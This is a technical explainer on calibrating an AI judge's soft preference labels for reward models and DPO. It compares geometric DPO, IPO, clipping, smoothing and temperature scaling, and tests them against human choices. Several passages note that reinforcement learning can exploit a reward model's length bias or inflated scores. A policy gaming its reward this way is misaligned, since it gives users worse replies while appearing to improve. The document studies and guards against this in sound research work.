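At a gap of 4, geometric DPO pushes harder on the doubtful pair than ordinary DPO does, because the sigmoid's input is only 0.4. The factor 2p − 1 works like a smaller β for that pair, which lets the policy move further. After long training, doubtful pairs can end up with larger gaps than clear ones. The next table compares the geometric loss with a plain weight outside the logarithm, (2p − 1)L(Δ). It assumes that gradient descent adjusts a single gap freely from 0, and it uses the same units of time as before.

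| Training time | Geometric, p = 0.55 | Geometric, p = 0.95 | Plain weight, p = 0.55 | Plain weight, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 4.43 | 4.84 | 2.18 | 4.46 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 7.43 | 4.57 | 6.80 |

Geometric DPO relies on training ending early because its theoretical guarantee assumes that the gap it learns is 2p − 1 times the gap from ordinary DPO. This is true at the start of training but not after long training. A plain weight keeps the gaps in the right order throughout training.

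### Results with PaLM 2 labels

The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. The data covered summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and Plasma Plan, a set of everyday plans. Most labels on the existing response pairs were extreme, so the researchers made new pairs by matching PaLM 2-L's responses with the preferred or human-written ones. They also made two variants of Plasma Plan with less confident labels. "Skewed" leaves out pairs with labels of 0.8 and above, and "Stairs" has more pairs at lower confidence. For ordinary DPO, they rounded the same labels to 0 or 1.

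The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each policy's response to a reference response that PaLM 2-L had written itself.

| Dataset | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
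| Plasma Plan Stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric DPO did best on every dataset, but it beat hard labels by only 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The larger differences arose because conservative DPO did badly where doubtful labels were common. The methods ranked in the same order on all three versions of Plasma Plan when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

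These results come from single training runs, so the significance tests cover variation between test prompts but not between runs. PaLM 2-L supplied the training labels, helped select the final checkpoints and judged the results, so a policy that learned PaLM 2-L's mistakes would be rated higher for them. In a check on plans, PaLM 2-L agreed with human choices 81% of the time.

### Whether accurate preferences make worse text

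*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes conservative DPO's low win rates to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. On Plasma Plan, the researchers used each policy's implicit rewards to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average, even though the plans it wrote were the least preferred. Ordinary DPO was right on 94% of pairs like those in training, but on 62% of pairs that included a GPT-4 plan and 66% of those with a GPT-3.5 plan. Geometric DPO lost less accuracy on these unfamiliar pairs.

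The proposed explanation is that the experiments used greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a policy with accurate preferences can still produce a mediocre response if the starting model strongly favoured that response.

This can be seen in a small artificial problem where a policy chooses among 100 actions whose true reward rises linearly. The starting distribution has two peaks, near actions 20 and 70. The researchers drew 500,000 training examples from this distribution, labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, and trained an explicit reward function with each of the three losses. They then calculated each policy by multiplying the starting distribution by e^r, where r is the learned reward. The policy's highest peak stayed in a low-reward region with the conservative loss, while the ordinary and geometric losses shifted more probability to high-reward actions.

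This doesn't show that the conservative loss learned a worse reward function. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability matches the true one, so with enough data it recovers the true reward gaps. The resulting policy is optimal for β = 1. Suppose the starting model chooses action A five times as often as action B, and B's reward is higher by 1. The correct gap multiplies B's odds by 2.7, so A remains more likely. A loss that exaggerates the gap to 3 multiplies the odds by 20, so B becomes more likely. A developer could get the same result from the correct gap by lowering β from 1 to 1/3.

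The same explanation may apply to the language models. The model trained with conservative DPO could have written worse plans because it stayed closer to its starting model, in which case a smaller β would help. The published comparison of β values covers ordinary and geometric DPO but not conservative DPO, so it doesn't test this explanation.

The case for ignoring near-ties is even weaker with a separate reward model. The reward model doesn't generate text, and the developer can adjust β after training it, but the model needs to learn which differences don't matter. Suppose it has learned from other pairs to score long responses 2 points higher, and the judge gives 0.5 to a pair that differs only in length. Training on that soft target shrinks the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.38. If the pair instead gets zero weight, it does nothing to reduce the gap, and reinforcement learning can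 exploit the preference for length.

Geometric averaging can also distort a reward model's scale when similar pairs have conflicting labels. Suppose the judge favours the first response in seven of ten such pairs and the second in the other three, always with confidence 0.6. Hard labels give a reward gap Δ of 0.85, whether or not each pair's loss is multiplied by a confidence weight. Soft targets give 0.16. The geometric loss is lowest when 0.2Δ = 0.85, so the gap is 4.24, although the judge was only 60% confident in each label.

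### A wrong label of 0.99

Weighting does little about confidently wrong labels, because a wrong label of 0.99 still gets a weight of 0.98. At the start of training, it pushes the reward gap in the wrong direction as hard as a soft target of 0.99 would. The weighted label also keeps widening the gap indefinitely, whereas the soft target would stop widening it at 4.60.

Weighting can give confident errors more influence than they have among hard labels, where one wrong label cancels one correct label. With weighting, a wrong label of 0.99 almost cancels five correct labels of 0.6, which have a combined weight of 1.0. This is reasonable if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, but harmful if its confident verdicts are no more reliable than its less confident ones.

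Some results for geometric DPO are more relevant to the problem of saturated labels. With the original response pairs, most labels were below 0.55 or above 0.95, so the weights worked almost like a filter that removed near-ties. Geometric DPO still beat ordinary DPO, by 1.5 points on Reddit TL;DR, 1.8 on Helpful and 1.4 on Harmless. Randomly flipping 30% of the Plasma Plan labels lowered geometric DPO's win rate from 85.5% to 81.1% and ordinary DPO's from 83.2% to 79.6%, so geometric DPO kept its lead but was no more resistant to wrong labels.

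A developer should therefore correct the judge's probabilities before turning them into weights. For the earlier judge, whose labels of 0.9 and 0.999 are right 85% and 95% of the time, this changes the weights from 0.80 and 0.998 to 0.70 and 0.90. If all the labels are 0.999, the correction lowers every weight equally, so it can't separate good labels from bad ones.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, got good results from a plain weight of 2p − 1, but their judge was quite different from a prompted language model. It was a small reward model, with 125 or 500 million parameters, which they trained on human choices for 30% of the data and used to label the rest. Its accuracy was only 63–69%. They scored each policy by how often an independent reward model preferred its responses to those of its starting model. In the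 experiment with Qwen models, weights of 2p − 1 averaged 72.7%, compared with 69.4% for weights of p, which range only from 0.5 to 1. Weighting also did better than keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs, averaging 72.3% compared with 68.5% across two model families.

Afzali and colleagues also report gains over an earlier method that used a small model's labels without weighting pairs by confidence. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the earlier method also trained its labeller differently, and in their tests labellers trained that way were right on only 52–57% of pairs. They call their confidence scores well calibrated because the scores lie between 0 and 1, but scores in that range can still fail to match accuracy. Each of their results comes from a single run.

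*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) ignores the judge's confidence and reduces a pair's weight when the policy being trained disagrees with the label. As in FA-DPO, the loss allows each pair its own probability of having a flipped label. The weight is the estimated probability that the label is correct. It starts at 1, and a penalty keeps it there unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. This method can therefore reduce the weight of a wrong label of 0.99, which confidence-based weighting can't do.

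They tested it on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with up to 30% of labels flipped at random, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. With 30% of labels flipped, the policy won 55% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. Against the same opponent, ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels won 35% and conservative DPO won 30%. The method also won 53% when no labels were flipped, so part of the gain was unrelated to the flips. It reduced the weight of 30–31% of the flipped pairs, but also of 11–13% of the correct ones.

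Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately a detector can tell whether a single label has been flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely, and the true preference on a pair is 0.8, even a detector that knows this preference will be wrong 20% of the time, falling to 1% when the preference is 0.99. They also warn that errors linked to features of the responses can mislead the initial policy, and wrong labels that the policy agrees with keep their full weight.

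### Regression onto a finite gap

IPO's squared loss gives each pair a finite target. For a soft label p, the target change in log-odds is (2p − 1)/(2β), which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of p − 0.5. A label of 0.99 therefore gives a target gap of 0.49. If the judge's accuracy supports only 0.85, the target gap should be 0.35, so the error is 0.14. The same mistake in the label produces an error of 2.86 under the Bradley-Terry loss, although the two reward scales differ.

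A developer could use the same target for a separate reward model by minimising (Δ − (p − 0.5))². When several pairs look alike, the best value of Δ is their average label minus 0.5, so near-ties still affect training and random errors average out. But σ(Δ) would no longer estimate the preference probability, and the developer would have to retune β for the smaller rewards.

The IPO experiments in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compare softening the target with weighting the loss. Geometric IPO multiplies the squared loss by (2p − 1)² and leaves the target at 1/(2β). The win rates are again measured against PaLM 2-L's responses.

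| Dataset | IPO, hard labels | IPO, soft target | Geometric IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Plasma Plan | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Plasma Plan Skewed | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Plasma Plan Stairs | 58.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% |

The soft target helped on two datasets and hurt on four, while geometric IPO did best on all six. But the researchers gave geometric IPO half the β of the other methods, which doubled its target change in log-odds. Its advantage may therefore come from a larger change to the policy as well as from the weights.

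Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take the target from a separate reward model. They add another argument against infinite targets, that these let DPO put nearly all the probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. If each response appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's loss is lowest when every rejected response has a probability of zero, but the preferred responses only need probabilities above zero.

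Their alternative trains an ordinary reward model and then fits the policy to its gaps:

loss = (reward model's gap − policy's implicit gap)²

The reward model's gaps are finite, so the policy's targets are too. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, up to a rescaling of β. Targets taken from a reward model can still be exaggerated, however. If overconfident labels have produced a gap of 6.91 in the reward model, the policy's target will be the same gap.

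Fisch and colleagues guard against a bad reward model by using a set of them. In theory, they choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the starting model across the set, after subtracting the KL penalty. In practice, they fit the policy to whichever reward model's gaps between paired responses are already closest to the policy's own, and add a second KL penalty for making the starting model's responses much less likely. The set has to contain at least one reasonable reward model. If the set is too varied, almost any change scores badly under some member, so the policy barely moves from the starting model.

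They tested this on summaries with an artificial length bias. One reward model supplied the true preferences, and they selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They also trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and using all five reward models generally worked best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. The gain was small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. There, the policy trained with the five reward models won 49.7% of comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%.

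The set of reward models helped because its members had different length biases. A set of checkpoints from a single reward model's training did not help. A developer who suspects that an AI judge favours long responses could build similar subsets from its labels, since length is easy to measure. To do the same for flattery, the developer would first need a reliable way to detect it.

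## Choosing a treatment and testing the reward model

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.99 on many pairs and is right on 85% of them. A developer can lower 0.99 to 0.85 by clipping at 0.85, smoothing with e = 0.143, or temperature scaling with T = 2.65. The three methods change other probabilities differently. The table shows each corrected label with its target reward gap in brackets.

| Judge's label | Gap without treatment | Clipping | Smoothing | Temperature scaling |
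|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.57 (0.29) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.85 (1.73) | 0.79 (1.30) | 0.70 (0.83) |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.85 (1.73) | 0.85 (1.73) | 0.85 (1.73) |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.85 (1.73) | 0.86 (1.79) | 0.93 (2.61) |

Clipping suits a judge whose labels are accurate up to about 0.85 but whose accuracy stops rising for labels above that. Smoothing suits a judge that would be calibrated if it didn't reverse a fixed share of its verdicts, for example by mixing up the two responses. Temperature scaling suits a judge whose log-odds are all too large by the same factor, so that even its labels of 0.6 are overstated.

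The quickest way to tell these judges apart is to check their accuracy on pairs labelled about 0.9, which should be 85%, 79% or 70%, depending on the judge. About 50 human-labelled pairs are usually enough to distinguish 85% from 70%, but distinguishing 85% from 79% requires about 260. If nearly all the labels are above 0.99, clipping and smoothing give almost the same result. Temperature scaling still gives different values to labels of 0.99 and 0.999, which helps only if the judge is more accurate on the pairs it labels 0.999.

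### Without human labels

A developer with no human choices can't measure the judge's accuracy. They can still average its labels over both orders of the responses and, if the judge is strong, have it answer without an explanation, but they would have to guess how much further to soften the labels.

Kargi and Salinas show how much the guess matters. Besides 0.75 and 0.95, they tried three other constant labels for the winner. These are the average errors in the language models' ratings, over eight judges:

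| Label for the winner | Average error in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 1 (hard label) | 45.8 |
| 0.95 | 35.4 |
| 0.85 | 19.5 |
| 0.75 | 17.5 |
| 0.65 | 27.0 |
| 0.55 | 40.9 |
| Calibrated from score differences | 17.8 |

Labels of 0.75 and 0.85 beat hard labels for every judge, so the guess doesn't have to be precise. But 0.55 was worse than hard labels for two of the eight judges. The experiment also didn't train a reward model. A judge that is right more often would need a higher constant, so a reasonable guess is the measured accuracy of a similar judge on similar pairs.

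Borrowing a fitted correction from another task is riskier. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, asked a 27-billion-parameter judge whether single answers were correct and read its token probabilities. They fitted Platt scaling on mathematics answers and applied it to four other kinds of task. The ECE rose on all four, most on instruction following, from 0.199 to 0.300. Part of the problem may be the offset in Platt scaling, which depends on the share of answers that are correct. That share was 36% in mathematics and 50% in instruction following. Preference labels don't need this offset, so a borrowed temperature may transfer better.

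### With a few hundred human labels

A few hundred human choices are enough to fit one parameter. The developer can fit T, e and the clipping limit separately on half of the choices, then keep whichever gives the lowest log loss on the other half. The developer should keep a further set of human choices for the final test of the reward model.

Fitting a separate parameter for each category gives unreliable values for small categories. Kargi and Salinas tried this for 13 languages. For ten of them, it changed the average rating error by at most 5 Elo points. For Czech, with 217 prompts, it raised the error from 80.8 to 102.7. A category needs its own fit only if the judge behaves very differently there. In that case, even a small number of labels can help. Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted the correction for another of their judges on 100 coding answers and lowered its ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

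If the judge is more accurate when it is more confident, discarding its least confident pairs is an alternative. Afzali and colleagues found that training on the most confident 30% of their small model's labels gave the highest accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Temperature scaling and smoothing don't change how pairs rank by confidence, so they don't change which pairs the filter removes. The remaining labels still need softening, because the filter keeps the most extreme ones.

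### With several raters per pair

When several people have judged each pair, a developer can train on the vote share, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) explains when labels like these should help. The label must equal the true preference on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer a response, a rater with a tie option could answer 1 (preferred) with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (tie) with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.8. Under this condition, coarse and fine labels lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but fine labels vary less, so the model needs fewer of them. In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

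An overconfident judge violates this condition because a judge that assigns 0.99 wherever the true preference is 0.85 is also wrong on average. The theory therefore supports using an AI judge's soft labels only after correcting them. It also supports giving human raters instructions that define their answers numerically. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

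When only a few raters compare two responses, the share preferring one of them is often 0 or 1. A developer might want to soften these shares, and one common method is to add an imaginary vote for each response, so that three votes out of three become 4/5 = 0.8. However, if the true preference is 0.8, labels from three raters average 0.68 after softening, whereas the raw shares average 0.8. The raw shares are better if the reward model averages over similar pairs, but the softened ones are safer if it memorises single pairs.

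Vote shares can also correct AI labels on pairs that nobody has rated. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, Li and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the mean squared difference between the judge's probabilities and Gemini's vote shares from 0.116 to 0.084, while fine-tuning the judge on vote shares reduced it only to 0.097. For Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning did slightly better than temperature scaling.

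### With saturated labels from a reasoning judge

If a reasoning judge gives nearly every pair a label above 0.99 in both orders, its confidence does little to show which verdicts are doubtful. The simplest treatment is to clip the labels at the judge's measured accuracy, which gives nearly every winner the same label. To separate close pairs from clear ones, the developer needs another signal, such as the difference between the scores the judge gives when it rates each response separately.

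Softening labels too much can hurt a reward model when the question has a definite answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained models to score individual steps of a solution. The soft label for a step was the share of eight continuations that reached the right answer. On 3 million examples, models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. After filtering halved the data and removed much of the noise, those trained on hard labels performed much better.

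The paper's explanation is that many correct steps had received labels below 1 because some continuations failed later, and that eight continuations give only a rough estimate. Such a label depends on both whether the step is right and how hard the rest of the problem is. A judge's probability that a step is correct doesn't have this fault, so the result isn't evidence against correcting an overconfident judge. But it suggests softening labels on factual questions only as far as the judge's error rate requires.

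### With a known bias

Softening the labels can't correct a judge that reliably prefers the wrong response. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface. Averaged over both response orders, the judges were right only 45.6% of the time. If a judge is right less than half the time at every level of confidence, the best temperature is infinite, which turns every label into 0.5.

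A developer can look for length bias without human labels. Kargi and Salinas selected pairs of responses that each judge had scored almost equally and measured how often it still preferred the longer one. The rate ranged from 55% for two Qwen judges to 81% for Gemma4-E4B. A rate far above 50% suggests length bias, though longer responses may be slightly better on some data.

To correct the bias, the developer can add it to the fitted correction. Li describes Platt scaling with extra features of this kind. For length, a suitable form is

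corrected label = σ(az + wd)

Here z is the judge's log-odds for the first response, and d is the base-2 logarithm of the first response's length divided by the second's. Suppose fitting to human choices gives a = 0.6 and w = −1. A label of 0.95 for the first response then becomes 0.68 if that response is twice as long as the second, and 0.94 if it is half as long. Temperature scaling would give both labels the same new value. The human sample needs enough pairs in which the shorter response is better, and the raters must not share the judge's bias.

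When the bias is hard to measure, the judge's internal representations may still contain the right answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on each judge's activations and human labels for the misleading pairs, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Much of this accuracy could have come from length, since always choosing the shorter response was right 79.9% of the time. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier was still right 68.6% of the time.

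Training the classifier requires access to the judge's activations, and it doesn't always help. On Anthropic's human preference data, the classifier scored 55.5%, compared with 58.2% for the judges' own averaged verdicts. Across eight datasets, the classifier helped most where length alone predicted human choices well. A developer can check how well length predicts those choices before training a classifier.

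### Combining treatments without softening twice

The order of the steps matters because each one changes the labels that the next one receives:

1. Average the judge's probabilities over response orders and any sampled explanations or principles.
2. Fit a correction for bias and overconfidence to the averaged labels.
3. Clip the corrected labels at the highest accuracy that the human sample supports.
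4. Compute any confidence weights from the final labels.

A developer who changes an earlier step should refit the later ones. For example, a temperature fitted to labels from one order will usually be too high for averaged labels, because averaging has already softened the labels for pairs where the two orders disagree.

A developer can easily soften labels twice by accident. Suppose a fitted correction has turned 0.99 into 0.85, and the training software also smooths labels with e = 0.143. The label falls to 0.75 and the target gap from 1.73 to 1.10. Applying the temperature of 2.65 a second time instead would lower the label from 0.85 to 0.66. Clipping at 0.85 a second time changes nothing, so clipping is a safe last step. Before training, the developer should check the target gap the software uses for a few known labels, with every smoothing option set as it will be in the real run.

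### A fair comparison

The right treatment depends on which of the judge's errors the reward model averages out. Developers can't determine this through calculations on the labels, so they have to train the reward models and compare them.

1. Query the judge once for each pair, save the log-probabilities, and make every version of the labels from that file.
2. Train a reward model on each version, starting from the same base model. Include hard labels, untreated soft labels, and a constant label equal to the judge's accuracy. The constant tests whether the judge's differences in confidence are useful at all.
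3. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds, changing the data order and the starting weights of the scoring layer.
4. Test the reward models on human choices that played no part in fitting the treatments. Use prompts from the reinforcement learning set and responses from the starting policy.
5. Before reinforcement learning, rescale the scores so that responses to the same prompt have the same average spread under every reward model and β has the same effect on each.
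6. Train policies at several values of β and compare them at similar KL divergences from the starting model.
7. Ask people to compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote them. A judge from another developer is a weaker substitute, and the judge that made the labels shouldn't be the evaluator.

Softening the labels often changes accuracy little, because it mostly changes how far apart two responses score, not which one scores higher. The best comparison uses the same pairs for both reward models and counts only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs and one is right on 60 of those, it is 2 percentage points more accurate, but two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time by chance.

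Log loss is more sensitive to exaggerated gaps. The developer should compute it once with the original gaps and again after multiplying them all by a constant fitted to a separate set of human choices. If a treatment's advantage disappears after this rescaling, the treatment changed only the scale of the rewards, and raising β would probably have worked just as well. Log loss should be computed from the gap between two responses' scores, because a single score has no fixed zero. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the sigmoid to a reward model's scores for single answers, the results predicted that 90% of the answers were correct, but only 47% were.

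The developer should also break down both accuracy and log loss by the judge's original confidence. Each bin then contains the same pairs for every reward model, so the developer can see whether an improvement comes from the saturated labels or the doubtful ones. It also helps to plot the distribution of gaps separately for pairs the judge labeled correctly and pairs it labeled incorrectly. A useful treatment shrinks the largest gaps more on the incorrectly labeled pairs. If the largest gaps shrink equally in both groups, the treatment hasn't helped the reward model tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

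### Why benchmarks can't replace the policy test

Choosing a treatment by the reward model's score on a public benchmark avoids the expense of training a policy for each option, but benchmarks predict some uses of a reward model better than others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models.

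Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so a benchmark could predict its results perfectly and still miss the exaggeration caused by saturated labels.

Even for best-of-N, reward models with similar accuracy can produce results of varying quality, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found when it used public reward models to choose among 32 responses from a Llama 3 model. In its synthetic experiments, accuracy predicted policy quality less well for reward models trained on different datasets than for different models trained on the same dataset.

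The choice of test prompts matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that reinforcement learning uses a reward model only on the training prompts and the policy's own responses, which may differ from those in a benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with their accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Benchmark accuracy was much less predictive of which reward model would produce the best policy, and it correlated negatively with policy improvement.

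*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own benchmark and reinforcement learning results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of six reward models. With so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't establish which benchmark is better.

### Signs of too little or too much softening

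The constant fitted to the reward gaps in the log-loss test is the simplest sign of an overconfident reward model. It is below 1 if people agree with the model less often than its gaps predict.

| Measurement | Too little softening | Too much softening |
|---|---|---|
| Constant that best fits the gaps to human choices | Well below 1 | Well above 1 |
| Pairs with the largest gaps | Many wrong choices | Almost no wrong choices, but modest predicted probabilities |
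| Clear safety violations | Large gaps even where the judge is wrong | Gaps hardly larger than those for minor style differences |
| Policy during training | Reward rises while human ratings fall, or replies become harsh or formulaic | Policy stays close to its starting model at the usual β |

For example, when the earlier judge's errors averaged out, clipping at 0.95 gave a gap of 2.25 instead of 2.94. The fitted constant would then be about 1.3, which is a reason to widen the clipping range. Opposite errors can still cancel out in a single constant. For instance, gaps may be too large on flattering responses and too small on safety violations, so the developer should repeat the check on each important category.

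Problems in the policy are harder to trace to the labels. A low β, long training or a biased judge can also produce formulaic replies, and a high β can also keep a policy close to its starting model. If the reward model's score gaps match human choices but the replies are still poor, changing the labels again is unlikely to help.

Disagreement between seeds is another sign of too much softening. If most reward gaps are about 0.1 and changing the seed also shifts them by about 0.1, many pairs will change order from one training run to the next. The developer can check for this before training any policy.

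### A test by training

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether training with a calibrated judge produces a better policy. Their judge, FxAI-DM, is a language model with an added layer that outputs a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. They asked it whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, averaged its probabilities over both option orders, and corrected them with Platt scaling. They fitted the correction on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and kept it fixed during training.

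The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, and the runs differed only in their reward. One run used an answer key, which shows roughly how much a perfect reward could achieve. Another used random rewards, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when rewards are random. A third based its reward on ordinary token probabilities from the language model on which FxAI-DM is based, with the same prompt and correction procedure.

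| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities | 75.5% |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The controls provide good evidence that the reward caused the improvement. FxAI-DM did 4.0 percentage points better than random rewards and about as well as using the answer key, despite having no access to the correct answers.

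The evidence that calibration caused the improvement is weaker. On the policy's own answers during training, FxAI-DM had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for token probabilities. But the policy trained with FxAI-DM was only 1.3 points more accurate at the end (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), and FxAI-DM was also slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which could also explain the difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy, because each reward had one training run and evaluating the same saved model twice gave results almost a full point apart.

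The difference is small partly because GRPO learns by comparing answers to the same problem. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal in those groups.

Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built FxAI-DM, and they tested the policy only on mathematics. Their experiment used the judge's probability directly as the reward, with no separate reward model. As with IPO, raising that probability from 0.85 to 0.99 adds only 0.14 to the reward, far less than it adds to a Bradley-Terry target gap, so we can't tell from the experiment how much saturated labels harm a reward model or which treatment would help it most.

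### How calibration changes during training

The same study shows that a correction that works on one set of answers can fail on another. On the full training set, FxAI-DM was slightly underconfident. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 steps. Token probabilities were 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained another policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. They used the same judge and correction, but FxAI-DM was now overconfident. Its average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct, and its ECE was 0.11. The policy reached 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

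The direction of the error matches the differences in the share of correct answers. In the data used to fit the correction, 36% of answers were correct. The policy got a higher share right on most of the full training set and a lower share right on the hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about 100 labelled hard answers, but they haven't tested whether this would improve the policy.

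A preference reward model has a similar problem, because reinforcement learning favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose that at first, true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across a policy's responses. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, and the other point is error. Later, the responses become more alike, and the variance of their true quality falls to a quarter of the variance of the errors. The same 2-point lead now means a response is only 0.4 points better on average. The reward model exaggerates differences in quality more than before, even though neither the model nor its labels have changed.

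A developer should therefore repeat the human check during reinforcement learning, using pairs of responses from the current policy. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will agree with it on 95% of a group of pairs. If the prediction is accurate, people will disagree with it on ten or more out of 100 of those pairs only about 3% of the time. A result that bad is a good reason to pause training, have the judge label new pairs from the current policy, refit the correction to fresh human choices, and retrain the reward model. Raising β without new labels would slow the policy's movement toward the overrated responses, but the reward model would still give them the highest scores.
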